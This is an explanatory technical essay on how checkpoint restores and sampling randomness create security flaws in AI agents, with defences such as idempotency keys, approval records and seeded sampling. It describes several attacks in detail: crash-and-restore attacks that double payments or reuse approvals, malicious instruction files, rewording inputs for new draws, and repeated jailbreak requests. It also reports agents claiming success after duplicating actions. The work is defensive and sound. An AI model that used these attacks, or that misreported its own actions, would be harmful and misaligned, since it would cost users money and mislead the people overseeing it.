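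Cline, a coding agent that works inside an editor, copies the project's files to a separate repository after every tool use. The user can then restore the files, the conversation, or both. Restoring the files does not bring back a deleted cloud server or recall an email, so the claim in Cline's *Checkpoints* that "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero" may be true of a bad edit but not of these actions.

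E2B rents out sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which agents can run programs. E2B's *Sandbox snapshots* explains that a snapshot captures the disk and memory of a running sandbox, and that a customer can start many new sandboxes from it. This is the widest boundary of the three, but it excludes everything outside the sandbox, which may include the conversation if the framework runs on another computer.

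Rollback features can leave out changes that a user would expect them to undo. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reverts edits made with its own editing tools, but not file changes made by shell commands or most subagents. Replit's rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it, and it never restores the production database. *Rewind sessions for agents*, a guide for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), describes a rewind that restores one session's data but not data shared across a user's sessions or the whole app. The guide advises against rewinding an active session because the rewind does not happen in a single transaction.

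### Fresh coins and an outside world that stays put

A restored agent usually gets fresh coins, because a language model uses new random numbers for each call. The agent may therefore choose different words, tools or arguments. Some products avoid part of this variation. For example, Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing* describes how Google's command-line agent saves the tool call that was about to run and proposes it again after a restore.

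Restoring a whole-machine snapshot can combine both kinds of reset. The model usually runs on its provider's computers and draws fresh randomness, while a program inside the sandbox may resume with its random number generator in an old state. An agent that signs messages inside its sandbox therefore needs the protection against repeated nonces described in the section on restored machines.

In the cryptographic model, only the adversary remembers the earlier run, but a bank still has a record of the transfer after someone restores the invoice agent. That record could protect the agent only if the bank can recognise the repeated request.

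### One transfer, two payments

Many payment services recognise repeated requests by a reference number. If a request arrives with a number they have already processed, they return the earlier result and move no money. This works for ordinary programs, which save the number and send it again when they retry.

Yusheng Zheng and colleagues show in *ACRFence* how a restored agent defeats this check. A user asks the agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and completes the transfer. A receipt service that Bob controls then crashes the agent, and the framework restores it to a point before the transfer. The agent makes up a new reference number, the bank treats the request as a new transfer, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. Repeating the coins, which made the attack on the square-root card work, would have prevented this loss because the bank would have recognised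 the old number.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, and with simulated versions of a bank, a cloud provider and an approval service. They placed each checkpoint after the agent had verified the details but before it took the irreversible action. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the 10 trials without one did. Ten trials with one model can't give a precise rate for other agents, but the comparison shows that the restore caused the duplicates. A stronger model would not necessarily do better, because its restored memory contains no sign that a payment has already happened.

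A restore can also bring back a used approval. In the second test, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token and deletes the data. An employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. When the server checked only the token's signature, both attempts to reuse a token succeeded. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. Two trials would normally be too few, but the first result is expected because a server that checks only a signature cannot tell a used token from a new one.

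The list of used tokens must also survive restores. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored Vault's own database from a snapshot. Preventing this requires state continuity, which the counters from the previous section, for example, can provide.

Zheng and colleagues also collected at least 45 reports of repeated or leftover tool actions from 12 agent frameworks and products, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Cursor and OpenAI's Agents library. They found no framework or product that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that steps run again after a restore and called the problem hard to fix in the current design. However, some reports concern ordinary retries or programs that started twice, with no restore. The survey shows that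 duplicates are common, but it doesn't measure how often attackers cause them.

The proposed defence, also called ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with this record. It would ignore details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and look at those that express the user's intention, such as the amount and the recipient. This rule is called replay-or-fork:

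- If the new call has the same meaning as a recorded one, ACRFence returns the recorded response and does not run the call again. This is a replay.
- If the meaning differs, ACRFence blocks the call and shows the agent the earlier one. The agent can proceed only by explicitly starting a new branch, called a fork.
- If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent before it tries.

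Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the second model would misjudge a call or how easily an attacker could mislead it. Some cases are ambiguous. Two transfers of $500 to Bob could be one payment made twice or the rent for two months, and even a careful reader couldn't tell which from the amount and recipient alone.

### Execution continuity and five ways to break it

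Wu and colleagues describe the general requirement, which they call execution continuity. Everything that matters for security after a restore must fit together in the way it could have done in a valid run without a rollback. This includes the agent's state, its decisions and assumptions, and the effects of its actions. A restored system is made up of three parts:

(saved parts as they were at the checkpoint; other parts in whatever state they are in; outside world as it is now).

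Even when a checkpoint is genuine and undamaged, restoring it can combine the agent's old state with external state that was not rolled back, in a way that no uninterrupted run could have produced. In other cases, an uninterrupted run could have produced the combination, but it allows a step that should no longer be available, such as a second payment under one approval. Wu and colleagues identify five failure modes.

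1. **Incomplete internal state coverage.** The checkpoint leaves out something the agent relies on. For example, an agent validates a configuration file and its framework saves the result. After a crash, the framework restores the result, but the system rebuilds the file from its original template. The agent then deploys a file that nobody has validated.
2. **Inconsistent checkpoint state.** The checkpoint contains all the necessary parts, but they come from different moments. The conversation may record that the tests passed while the restored files date from before the repair that made them pass.
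3. **External state mismatch.** Something outside has changed since the checkpoint. An agent restores a list of employees who may receive confidential documents, and sends the next one to somebody who has since left the company.
4. **Unbound nondeterministic replay.** The agent repeats a random step and gets a different outcome that matters for security. Suppose a release check runs a random sample of tests and finds a defect, but the agent crashes before it saves the result. After the restore, a new sample misses the defect and the agent releases the software. An attacker who can cause many restores can wait for a favourable sample.
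5. **Unrecorded external effects.** The agent acts on the outside world and then loses its record of the action. For example, it requests a new cloud password, crashes before writing it down, and requests another. The first password remains valid, but nobody is keeping track of it.

Wu and colleagues built three attacks on existing systems to show that attackers can exploit these failures. In Hermes, a general-purpose agent, they used a genuine check of a repository's cleaned version to get the version containing malware released. In Cline, they caused a mail-forwarding rule meant for a test mailbox to be applied to a real one. In LangGraph, they obtained two payments under one approval. In each attack, the attacker controlled only a file of instructions that the agent loaded or an outside service that it used, and did not alter any checkpoint or the restore function.

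### How often the failures occur

Wu and colleagues then ran 347 tasks from two sets of agent tests, TerminalBench and AgentBench, on each of five systems, 1,735 runs in all. The agents used the model DeepSeek-V4. For each run, an automated pipeline picked one checkpoint at random, restored it with the system's own function, and checked for the five failures. The table below shows the share of each system's 347 runs in which a failure occurred.

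| System | What it saves | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent state | External mismatch | Unbound replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework records | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | Framework records | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | Files | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | Files | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | Whole machine | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | Below 1% |
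| All runs | | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

The whole-machine snapshots eliminated the two internal failures because they capture files and memory at the same moment, but they did not prevent the failures that involve the outside world or new random choices. Systems that save files were particularly prone to inconsistent state. Hermes restores the chosen version of the files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation, and Cline lets the user restore either part alone. Hermes checkpoints are now off by default, according to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, so the Hermes figures apply only to users who have turned them on.

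The systems save checkpoints at different times, so the table does not rank them by security. CrewAI, for example, had no external mismatches because it saved its checkpoints before the agent had consulted any outside source.

These rates also depend on a broad definition of security. The pipeline counted state as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. For unbound replay, it reran the steps after the checkpoint three times and looked for such a change. Many of these failures would spoil the agent's work without helping an attacker. But Wu and colleagues selected 30 of the failures and exploited all 30 with malicious instruction files. They also inspected every run by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported failures were real. The pipeline missed one in ten unrecorded effects and almost none of the other failures.

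The low rate of unrecorded effects is weak evidence about agents that make payments, because few of the 347 tasks involved lasting actions on outside services. Wu and colleagues therefore built 96 workflows around payments, messages and changes to online resources. They interrupted each workflow between the action and the checkpoint that recorded it. When the agent acted before saving, 90 of the 96 restores led to a failure, typically a repeated action. When it saved before acting, 93 failed, typically because the agent skipped an action that had never happened. Changing the order therefore does not fix the problem. These figures do not predict how often real agents fail, because every interruption came at the worst possible moment.

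### Request numbers and approvals that survive a restore

Since neither order works, the service has to recognise a repeated request, usually by using an idempotency key. This is a request number that the service will act on only once, like the bank's reference number above. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how much such keys help when a request fails and the agent cannot tell whether it took effect. The tests covered nine recent models and 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email and other tasks.

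When the six strongest models could look up what had happened, they repeated an action in only 0.5% of runs where its confirmation had been lost. But they caused a duplicate in 56% of runs where the original request was delayed, and in 74% of runs where the network delivered one request twice.

Li proves that an agent cannot reliably handle delayed requests by checking records unless it knows the longest possible delay. Suppose a transfer times out and does not appear in the bank's records. If the request was lost, the agent has to resend it to finish the task. If the request is still on its way, the agent sees identical records, so it also resends the request, and both transfers go through. When keys were available for every action, the models usually used them without a reminder, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the delayed-request runs, none of the 432 retries that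 reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent their first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

Li therefore recommends that the software around the model assign one key to each intended action. This is more important after a restore, because the restored agent may have lost its key, while Li's agents still had theirs in the conversation when they retried. The software must store the key outside the recovery boundary or be able to compute it again.

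AWS's *Implement idempotent task execution patterns* suggests computing the key from the operation's inputs, which resembles the derived randomness that protects resettable provers. If the key depends on a payment note that the model rewrites after each restore, the key changes and the bank pays twice. If the key depends only on the amount and the recipient, the bank will refuse next month's rent as a duplicate. Including the approval number solves both problems if each payment has its own approval.

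Approvals need similar treatment. A single-use token cannot be used twice, but an agent that is unsure whether its action succeeded may request another token for the same approval. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs with uncertain outcomes. The rate was 58% when a confirmation was lost and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. When a system tracked only tokens, it issued a new one for every such request.

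Their system, CapLease, keeps a record of the approval itself on a server. The record contains the exact action, the user's confirmation and the number of permitted uses. Each use passes through three stages:

1. **Issued:** the server has recorded the permission, and a repeated request returns this record instead of creating another.
2. **Prepared:** the server has reserved the use and computed its idempotency key from the record's number, the number of the use and the name of the tool.
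3. **Committed:** the outside service has returned a receipt with the same key.

After a crash in the second stage, the system retries with the same key. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted processes on 12,000 schedules and found no duplicates, as long as the outside service respected the keys. The three stages take less than a millisecond on average. A plain server database with the same records worked equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record and does not require a special token. Like the list of used tokens, this record must never return to an earlier state.

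The same principle applies when an operator restores an older version of the agent itself. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) proposes requiring new authorisation for the older version, so that it does not regain spent budgets or used approvals.

Some services don't accept idempotency keys. For these, AWS recommends running a step at most once, with no automatic retry. The risk then is a missed payment instead of a double one, so a person should check the service's records whenever the outcome is unclear.

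### An audit in five steps

*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that run for long periods and found only 27 that offer any way to roll back. An operator will therefore often have to test a system directly. The following audit should use test copies of the outside services, so that a failure does not send real money.

1. **List the irreversible actions.** Include payments, messages, deletions and new passwords, and also anything the agent can do through shell commands or subagents. For each action, note whether the service accepts an idempotency key and whether someone can look up the result.

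2. **Bind each approval to its object, and mark it as used on the server.** The approval for a payment should name the invoice, the amount and the recipient. The approval for a file should contain a hash of its contents, so that it does not cover another version. Replace words whose meaning depends on the moment with exact values. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 such expressions in their runs, including "now" 222 times. An approval to pay "the current invoice" may apply to a different invoice after a restore.

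3. **Log outside effects beyond the recovery boundary.** Before each irreversible action, write down the intended action, its approval and its key. Afterwards, add the service's response. If an entry has no response, the action may or may not have happened, and the agent should ask the service before it continues. LangChain recommends wrapping such actions in tasks, whose saved results LangGraph reuses when a run resumes. This does not help if the crash comes after the action but before LangGraph has saved the result.

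4. **Restore the agent.** For each action on the list, interrupt the agent before it sends the request, after the service has acted but before the agent has saved the result, and after it has saved the result. Try every restore option, including files alone and conversation alone. If the system can start several copies from one snapshot, start two. Repeat each test, because the agent draws fresh coins every time. Ten restores without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in four.

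5. **Compare the records.** Check the outside services' records against the log and the approvals. The agent's own report is not enough, because agents in Li's tests reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. The table below lists common findings.

| Finding | Likely failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two payments under one approval | Unrecorded effect | Compute the idempotency key from the approval |
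| A password or server that is missing from the log | Unrecorded effect | Log the intended action before the request |
| A file that differs from the approved version | Incomplete coverage or inconsistent state | Restore files and conversation together, and check the hash before use |
| An action on the wrong account or for the wrong person | External mismatch | Look up accounts and permissions again after every restore |
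| A check that fails, then passes after a restore with nothing repaired | Unbound replay | Save the first result outside the checkpoint and keep it |

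## Fixing or deriving the randomness of a language model

Suppose a dishonest supplier sends the invoice agent from the previous section a bill with altered bank details. The model holds the invoice with probability 90%, asks a manager with probability 8%, and pays with probability 2%. The supplier can also crash the agent, so that the framework restores it to the moment before this decision. The model draws fresh coins after each restore, so the probability that it decides to pay at least once in n runs is

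1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If a model has a 2% chance of making a particular decision on each independent run, the chance that it does so at least once is about 51% after 35 runs and 87% after 100. Wu and colleagues call this effect retry amplification. If the random draw depended only on the context (all the text the model reads before it decides), repeating the same context would give the same decision, and the probability would stay at 2%.

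The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success. If 2% is an average over different invoices, the true figure is lower than the formula gives. For example, if half of all invoices have a 4% chance and the other half have none, 100 runs lead to a payment for 98% of the first half, which is 49% of all invoices. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the chance of success as an unknown quantity with a distribution.

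Repeating a harmful request can get a real model to answer it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated 50 harmful requests 100 times each without changing a word, and about 42% of the requests got a harmful answer at least once. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that checking only the model's most likely answer would miss such risks.

### Seeded sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the server that runs the model picks one at random. The server can derive these random picks much as a resettable prover derives its coins:

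1. Collect the whole context, including hidden instructions and the results of earlier tool calls.
2. Apply a pseudorandom function with a secret key to the context. The output is the seed.
3. For each new token, compute a number between 0 and 1 from the seed and the token's position in the answer.
4. Place the possible tokens side by side on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and pick the one at the computed number.

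For the fraudulent invoice, "hold" covers the line from 0 to 0.90, "ask" from 0.90 to 0.98, and "pay" from 0.98 to 1. If the computed number is 0.37, the agent holds the invoice. After a restore, the context is the same, so the number is still 0.37 and the agent holds the invoice again. Over many different contexts, the numbers are spread evenly along the line, so the model still chooses "pay" 2% of the time.

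Similar methods already exist for watermarking, which hides a pattern in generated text so that the provider can later recognise it. *Mark My Words* (2023) describes several that always give the same text for the same key and prompt. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, study the version in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. It computes a separate number ξ between 0 and 1 for each token and picks the token with the largest value of

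ξ^(1/p),

where p is the token's probability. If the numbers for "hold", "ask" and "pay" are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.60, the values are about 0.67, 0.0002 and almost 0, so the agent holds the invoice. Each token still wins with exactly its own probability.

SGLang, another serving program, lets users send a seed with each request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the same input and seed then always give the same sample. This is useful for debugging, but an attacker who can choose the seed can try many of them. To protect against resets, the server has to compute the seed itself and ignore any that a user sends.

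### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At temperature zero the server always picks the most likely token, so it needs no random numbers, and a restored agent should repeat itself exactly, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab experiment in which a large Qwen model was asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

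The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238 rounds to 1,240. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics processors group their additions. The probabilities therefore change slightly with the number of other users. Usually the model still chooses the same tokens, but the change can reverse the order of two almost equally likely tokens, and the model then chooses all later tokens based on a different text.

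Seeded sampling has the same weakness when the computed number lies close to the boundary between two tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random draw, but the server must also add numbers in a fixed order to keep the probabilities the same.

An attacker can influence the batch size by sending other requests at the same time. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a change in load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the content of the other requests made no difference. Results were identical to the last bit when the type of processor, the software, the number format, the division of work between processors and the batch size all stayed the same, except in a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. An operator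 who records the batch size can therefore recompute an answer later to check it, without slowing the server.

A restore can change the order of additions. In the original run, the model generates its text one token at a time. After a restore, the server may process the same text in a single pass, or reuse stored results for part of it. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that reusing stored results can change an answer even when the server handles only one request at a time. Temperature zero therefore does not reliably prevent the duplicate payments described in *ACRFence*.

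### What repeatable output costs

Thinking Machines Lab solved the rounding problem with batch-invariant kernels, small programs for graphics processors that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. vLLM and SGLang now offer deterministic modes that work this way, but these modes can be slow. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured a loss of up to 74% in tokens per second. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single request can slow down all the others. When one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

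Newer methods reduce this overhead in different ways. The figures in the table come from different models and workloads, so they show only roughly how large the overhead is.

| Source | Method | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Kernels with a fixed order of additions | 42 to 55 seconds for a task that normally takes 26 |
| LMSYS, 2025 | The same approach, built into SGLang | 34% slower than normal on average |
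| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | Generate tokens at full speed, recompute them in a fixed way, and redo any that differ | Slowdown grows with the share of requests that need repeatable answers |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | Read each prompt separately, then fill every batch up to the same size | 15–324% more tokens per second than vLLM's deterministic mode |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Keep fast kernels, but fix the settings that normally depend on the batch | 4–17% more time per token than normal |

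LMSYS ran its speed tests without reusing stored results, so its figure does not include any slowdown from making that reuse repeatable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead for a model developed with batch-invariant kernels from the start. The method of Gond and colleagues is useful for agents because the operator can request repeatable answers only for decisions that matter, such as payments.

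Some deterministic modes do not always give identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the exact numbers from which servers compute token probabilities. For a small Llama model, the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang mostly gave identical results. For a small Gemma model, all four tested configurations showed differences. Differences were especially common when text the model had generated was fed back to it as a prompt, as happens after a restore. One SGLang configuration matched in only 3 of 384 such comparisons for either model. These differences are often too small to change the answer, but an attacker needs only one that does. Qin and colleagues built a server with a computer-checked proof that its results do not depend on batching or stored results, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons. It generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly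 than SGLang's.

Even a perfect deterministic mode applies only to one setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, kernel version or number format from their guarantee. If an operator restores an old checkpoint after a software update or on a different type of processor, the agent may make a different choice with the same seed.

### When the user can change the wording

In the repaired cryptographic protocols, when a verifier changes its determining message, the prover uses new coins, and answers made with unrelated coins tell the verifier nothing about the secret. A language model lacks this protection because a single bad answer is enough to cause harm. The supplier can add a greeting to the invoice, replace "payment due" with "please pay", or insert a space. Each version is a new context with a new seed and another 2% chance of a payment, so a hundred versions again lead to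 a payment with probability 87%.

Seeded sampling therefore helps only against an adversary who can restore the agent but cannot change anything it reads before the decision. An outside service that can crash the agent may be such an adversary, for example if the agent contacts it only after deciding. But if the agent reads the service's reply before deciding, the service can change one character of its reply after each restore and get a new draw. An operator should list everyone who can add text to the context before relying on a seed.

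Diffix, a commercial system that answers statistical questions about confidential databases, illustrates the effect of rewording. It adds random noise to every count to hide any one person's contribution. Analysts could average out fresh noise by repeating a question, so Diffix computes the noise for each condition in a question, such as "age = 37", from a hash of the condition's text and a secret value. A second layer of noise also depends on which people match the question. A repeated question gets the same answer, so the designers saw no need to limit the number of questions.

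Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, obtained new noise by adding conditions that change the question's text without changing who matches it, such as "age is below 200". Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Bob has an illness and knows enough about him to single him out. The attacker proceeds in rounds:

1. Choose a new condition that excludes nobody.
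2. Ask how many people without the illness match this condition and most of what is known about Bob.
3. Ask again, with one more condition that excludes Bob.
4. Subtract the second answer from the first.

If Bob has the illness, he is in neither count, so both questions cover the same people. Most of the noise cancels out, and the difference between the two answers is the same in every round. If Bob does not have it, he is in only the first count, so the noise does not cancel and the difference varies from round to round.

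On four real datasets, the attack inferred secrets with 93.3% to 97.1% accuracy, using a median of 304 questions per person. A faster version needed at most 32 questions and was right 91.7% of the time, but worked for only 55% of people. A limit on the number of questions would have to be very low to stop the attack. Filtering out conditions that exclude nobody would be slow, and Gadotti and colleagues warn that it could create new weaknesses. Filtering would be even harder for a language model, because ordinary language offers many more ways to repeat a question than a database query does.

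The attack also exploited how Diffix's noise depended on confidential data. A seed computed from hidden text can leak information in a similar way. If a user repeats a question and gets a different answer, the user learns that the hidden text has changed.

### Three partial remedies

**Reducing requests to a standard form.** The invoice agent could convert every invoice into a few fields and discard the original text. Suppose the fields are the order number, the amount to the nearest $100 and one of five descriptions. If a supplier can choose among ten amounts and five descriptions for one order, there are 50 possible forms. The probability that at least one leads to a payment is 64%. If the agent takes the amount from the company's own records, five forms remain and the probability falls to about 10%. The model must see only the standard form, because the original wording could otherwise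 influence its decision. As a result, it can't consider unusual but important details. The conversion also has to be repeatable and hard to manipulate, which is difficult to achieve if another language model does it.

**One draw per task or customer.** The server can compute the seed from only its key and the order number, so that every version of the invoice uses the same random number. If "pay" always occupies the upper end of the line from 0 to 1, a random number of 0.37 leads to a payment only if some wording raises the probability of "pay" above 63%. The chance that at least one of a hundred wordings succeeds therefore equals the highest probability that any of them reaches. If no wording exceeds 2%, the chance is at most 2%.

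This calculation holds only if the decision is a single draw. Many agents write out their reasoning first, and an average payment probability of 2% may combine reasoning that almost always ends in payment with reasoning that never does. Rewording the request can change the reasoning, so the highest probability of payment may be close to 100%. The supplier can also get a new number by opening another order or registering another company. If the seed depends only on the customer, a customer whose number is 0.99 gets every choice that has a 2% probability, in every task.

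Guo and colleagues measured the effect of leaving the prompt out of the seed, as vLLM's default watermark does by computing its random numbers only from the last four tokens of the answer. They requested ten short answers to each of 600 trivia questions. Even with a random string added to each prompt, all ten answers were identical for 81% of the questions, compared with 36% under ordinary sampling. For maths problems with longer solutions, the figure was only 2%. Without the random strings, 99.9% of the trivia questions got ten identical answers. Agreement between the answers then predicted correctness no better than chance, which is a problem for applications that treat agreement as a sign of confidence. The server could add the number of each answer to the seed's input, but it would need to limit how many answers a user can request, because each one gives the user another random draw.

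The server can **store its first decision** on each request and return it whenever the request comes back. That decision can use ordinary randomness, so the server needs neither a secret key to derive the randomness nor a deterministic mode, and stored decisions survive software updates. The record must be permanent, shared by all copies of the agent, and as well protected against rollback as a counter of password attempts. The server must also save each decision before revealing it. Because conversations may contain private data, the server can store a keyed hash of each request instead of its text and use the hash to find the decision. A reworded request does not match the record, so this method works best with a standard form for requests or an order number.

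### If the key or the weights leak

Seeded sampling requires the attacker to submit each wording to the real agent, where the operator can count the attempts. Someone who has both the secret key and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can instead run their own copy, provided that they also know the rest of the context. They can try a thousand invoices on the copy and send only one that the agent will pay. Limits on repeated requests do not help, because the company receives a single ordinary-looking invoice. A cheating prover can likewise test many attempts privately with Fiat–Shamir.

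If a decision is made in a single draw, an attacker may need only the key, not the weights. The supplier can use the key to try different wordings until one gives a number above 0.98, which takes about 50 attempts on average. If the draw depends only on the order number, the supplier can use the key to find which orders are worth attacking. With a standard form, the supplier can find which combination of fields to submit. The key doesn't affect stored answers, but an attacker who has it can predict new ones if the server derives them from a seed.

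An adversary who has the weights but not the key can work out which wordings are most likely to lead to a payment, but not how the draw will turn out. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so its protection depends entirely on keeping the key secret. If the key leaks, the operator has to replace it, but replacing it gives every earlier request a new draw unless the server has stored the answer.

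An adversary who can control the random numbers is more dangerous than one who only knows them. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang et al., 2026) describes an attack that tampered with the random number generator of GPT-2, a small model. The attack forced the model to produce a chosen token in 99.6% of trials without changing its probabilities. The program that computes the seeds therefore needs as much protection as the key.

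### Bad policies and bad draws

Fixed randomness limits how often one person can draw a new response, but it does not change the odds that a response is wrong. If 1,000 suppliers each send one fraudulent invoice, the agent will pay about 20 on average, whether or not its randomness is fixed. To reduce that number, the company needs a better model or a rule, such as requiring a manager to approve every change of bank details. Fixed randomness also does not protect a secret that correct answers reveal, such as the seller's reservation price.

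A fixed draw also makes mistakes permanent. *ADS-C* (2026) describes this trade-off for a system that distorts a classifier's answers so that competitors cannot use them to train a copy. Like Diffix, the system computes the distortion from the input so that competitors cannot average it out by repeating queries, but this also means it always gets the same inputs wrong.

Reusing the same seed can defeat the purpose of an agent's checkpoint. If the model writes a faulty command that crashes the agent, the restored agent will write the same command and crash again, whereas a second attempt with fresh randomness might well have succeeded. The operator therefore needs a controlled way to request a new draw, such as an attempt number included in the input used to derive the seed. Only the operator should be able to increase this number, and the server must store it outside the recovery boundary.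 The number of attempts also needs a limit, because each one adds to the risk. If each attempt has a 2% chance of a harmful choice, the chance of at least one in three attempts is 5.9%.

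## Rewinding an agent in order to test it

An examiner can use rewinding too. Suppose a witness says that Ann, Ben and Carl spent an evening in a house with two rooms, a kitchen and a study, and that no two of them were ever in the same room. This is impossible, but an examiner who may ask about only two people at a time can miss the lie, because the witness can answer "kitchen" for the first person and "study" for the second, whoever they are.

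If the examiner rewinds the witness between the two questions, or asks two copies one question each, each answer depends only on the name in the question. Whatever rule the witness follows, it puts two of the three people in the same room, so a randomly chosen pair exposes the lie at least one time in three. The lie survives 20 such pairs with probability at most (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%.

### What a forgetful prover lets a verifier check

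Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, compare this method to questioning two suspected bank robbers in separate rooms. They study a non-adaptive prover, which must fix its answers to all possible questions before the conversation begins, so each answer depends only on the current question.

This restriction greatly increases what an efficient verifier can check. If the prover can adapt, the verifier can check exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that if the prover is non-adaptive, the verifier can check every problem in NEXP, where solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check directly. Most researchers believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE.

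A non-adaptive prover is like a book with one entry for every possible question. If questions are 100 bits long, the book has 2¹⁰⁰ entries. The verifier can read only a few entries, but the prover cannot change the rest in response.

A few random checks would still miss a single false entry. The proof by Babai and colleagues therefore requires the book to list the values of a low-degree polynomial, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere. For example, two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so their values at the same 1,000 inputs differ in at least 999 places. The verifier must also test that the entries come from such a polynomial, and showing how to do this was one of the main steps in the proof.

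A verifier that can't rewind the prover can use a second one. It asks the first prover all its questions, then asks the second just one of them, chosen at random. The second prover hasn't heard the others, so it can't adapt its answer to them. If there are ten questions and the first prover's adapted answers differ from those the second would give on even one, the verifier has at least a 10% chance of noticing, and it can repeat the check to raise that chance. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* shows that this check can fail if the two provers share entangled quantum particles.

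### Cross-examination in AI debates

*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI agents answer a question and take turns making statements, then a human judge picks the winner. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject, because an honest debater can point to one small step where the opponent's argument fails. In theory, debates of this kind can settle every problem in PSPACE.

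Trials with human debaters showed that a dishonest debater could use a vague term and decide what it meant only after the opponent had attacked it. Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent questions the first count, and 5 and 7 if the opponent questions the second. Each reply sounds reasonable, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

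To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it, a debater may at any point erase the opponent's memory of the current debate, ask it whether a statement is true, and bring the answer back into the debate. In the example, the honest debater asks an earlier copy of the opponent whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers no, the second range contains only one prime. If it answers yes, the ranges overlap and the total is wrong. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

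With such a short argument, the honest debater could just point out the overlap. Cross-examination matters more when an argument is too long for the judge to read. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a huge computation. The honest debater can ask separate copies of the opponent for individual bits of the intermediate results, find a step where the bits are inconsistent, and show the judge only the bits from that step. The opponent has to answer like a non-adaptive prover, so debates with cross-examination can settle problems in NEXP. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can predict each other's answers.

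*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol for debaters with limited computing power. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that location. For a computation of T steps, the debaters' work grows in proportion to T × log T, while the judge's time grows only with log T. The judge needs a fixed number of outside judgements, such as a person's opinion, however long the computation is. If the debaters are language models, an operator can cross-examine one by removing the earlier messages from its context.

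*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines a version of debate for computations that involve chance. At each step, one debater states the probability of the next result. The other either accepts this figure or stops the debate to dispute it, in which case the judge has to settle only that claim.

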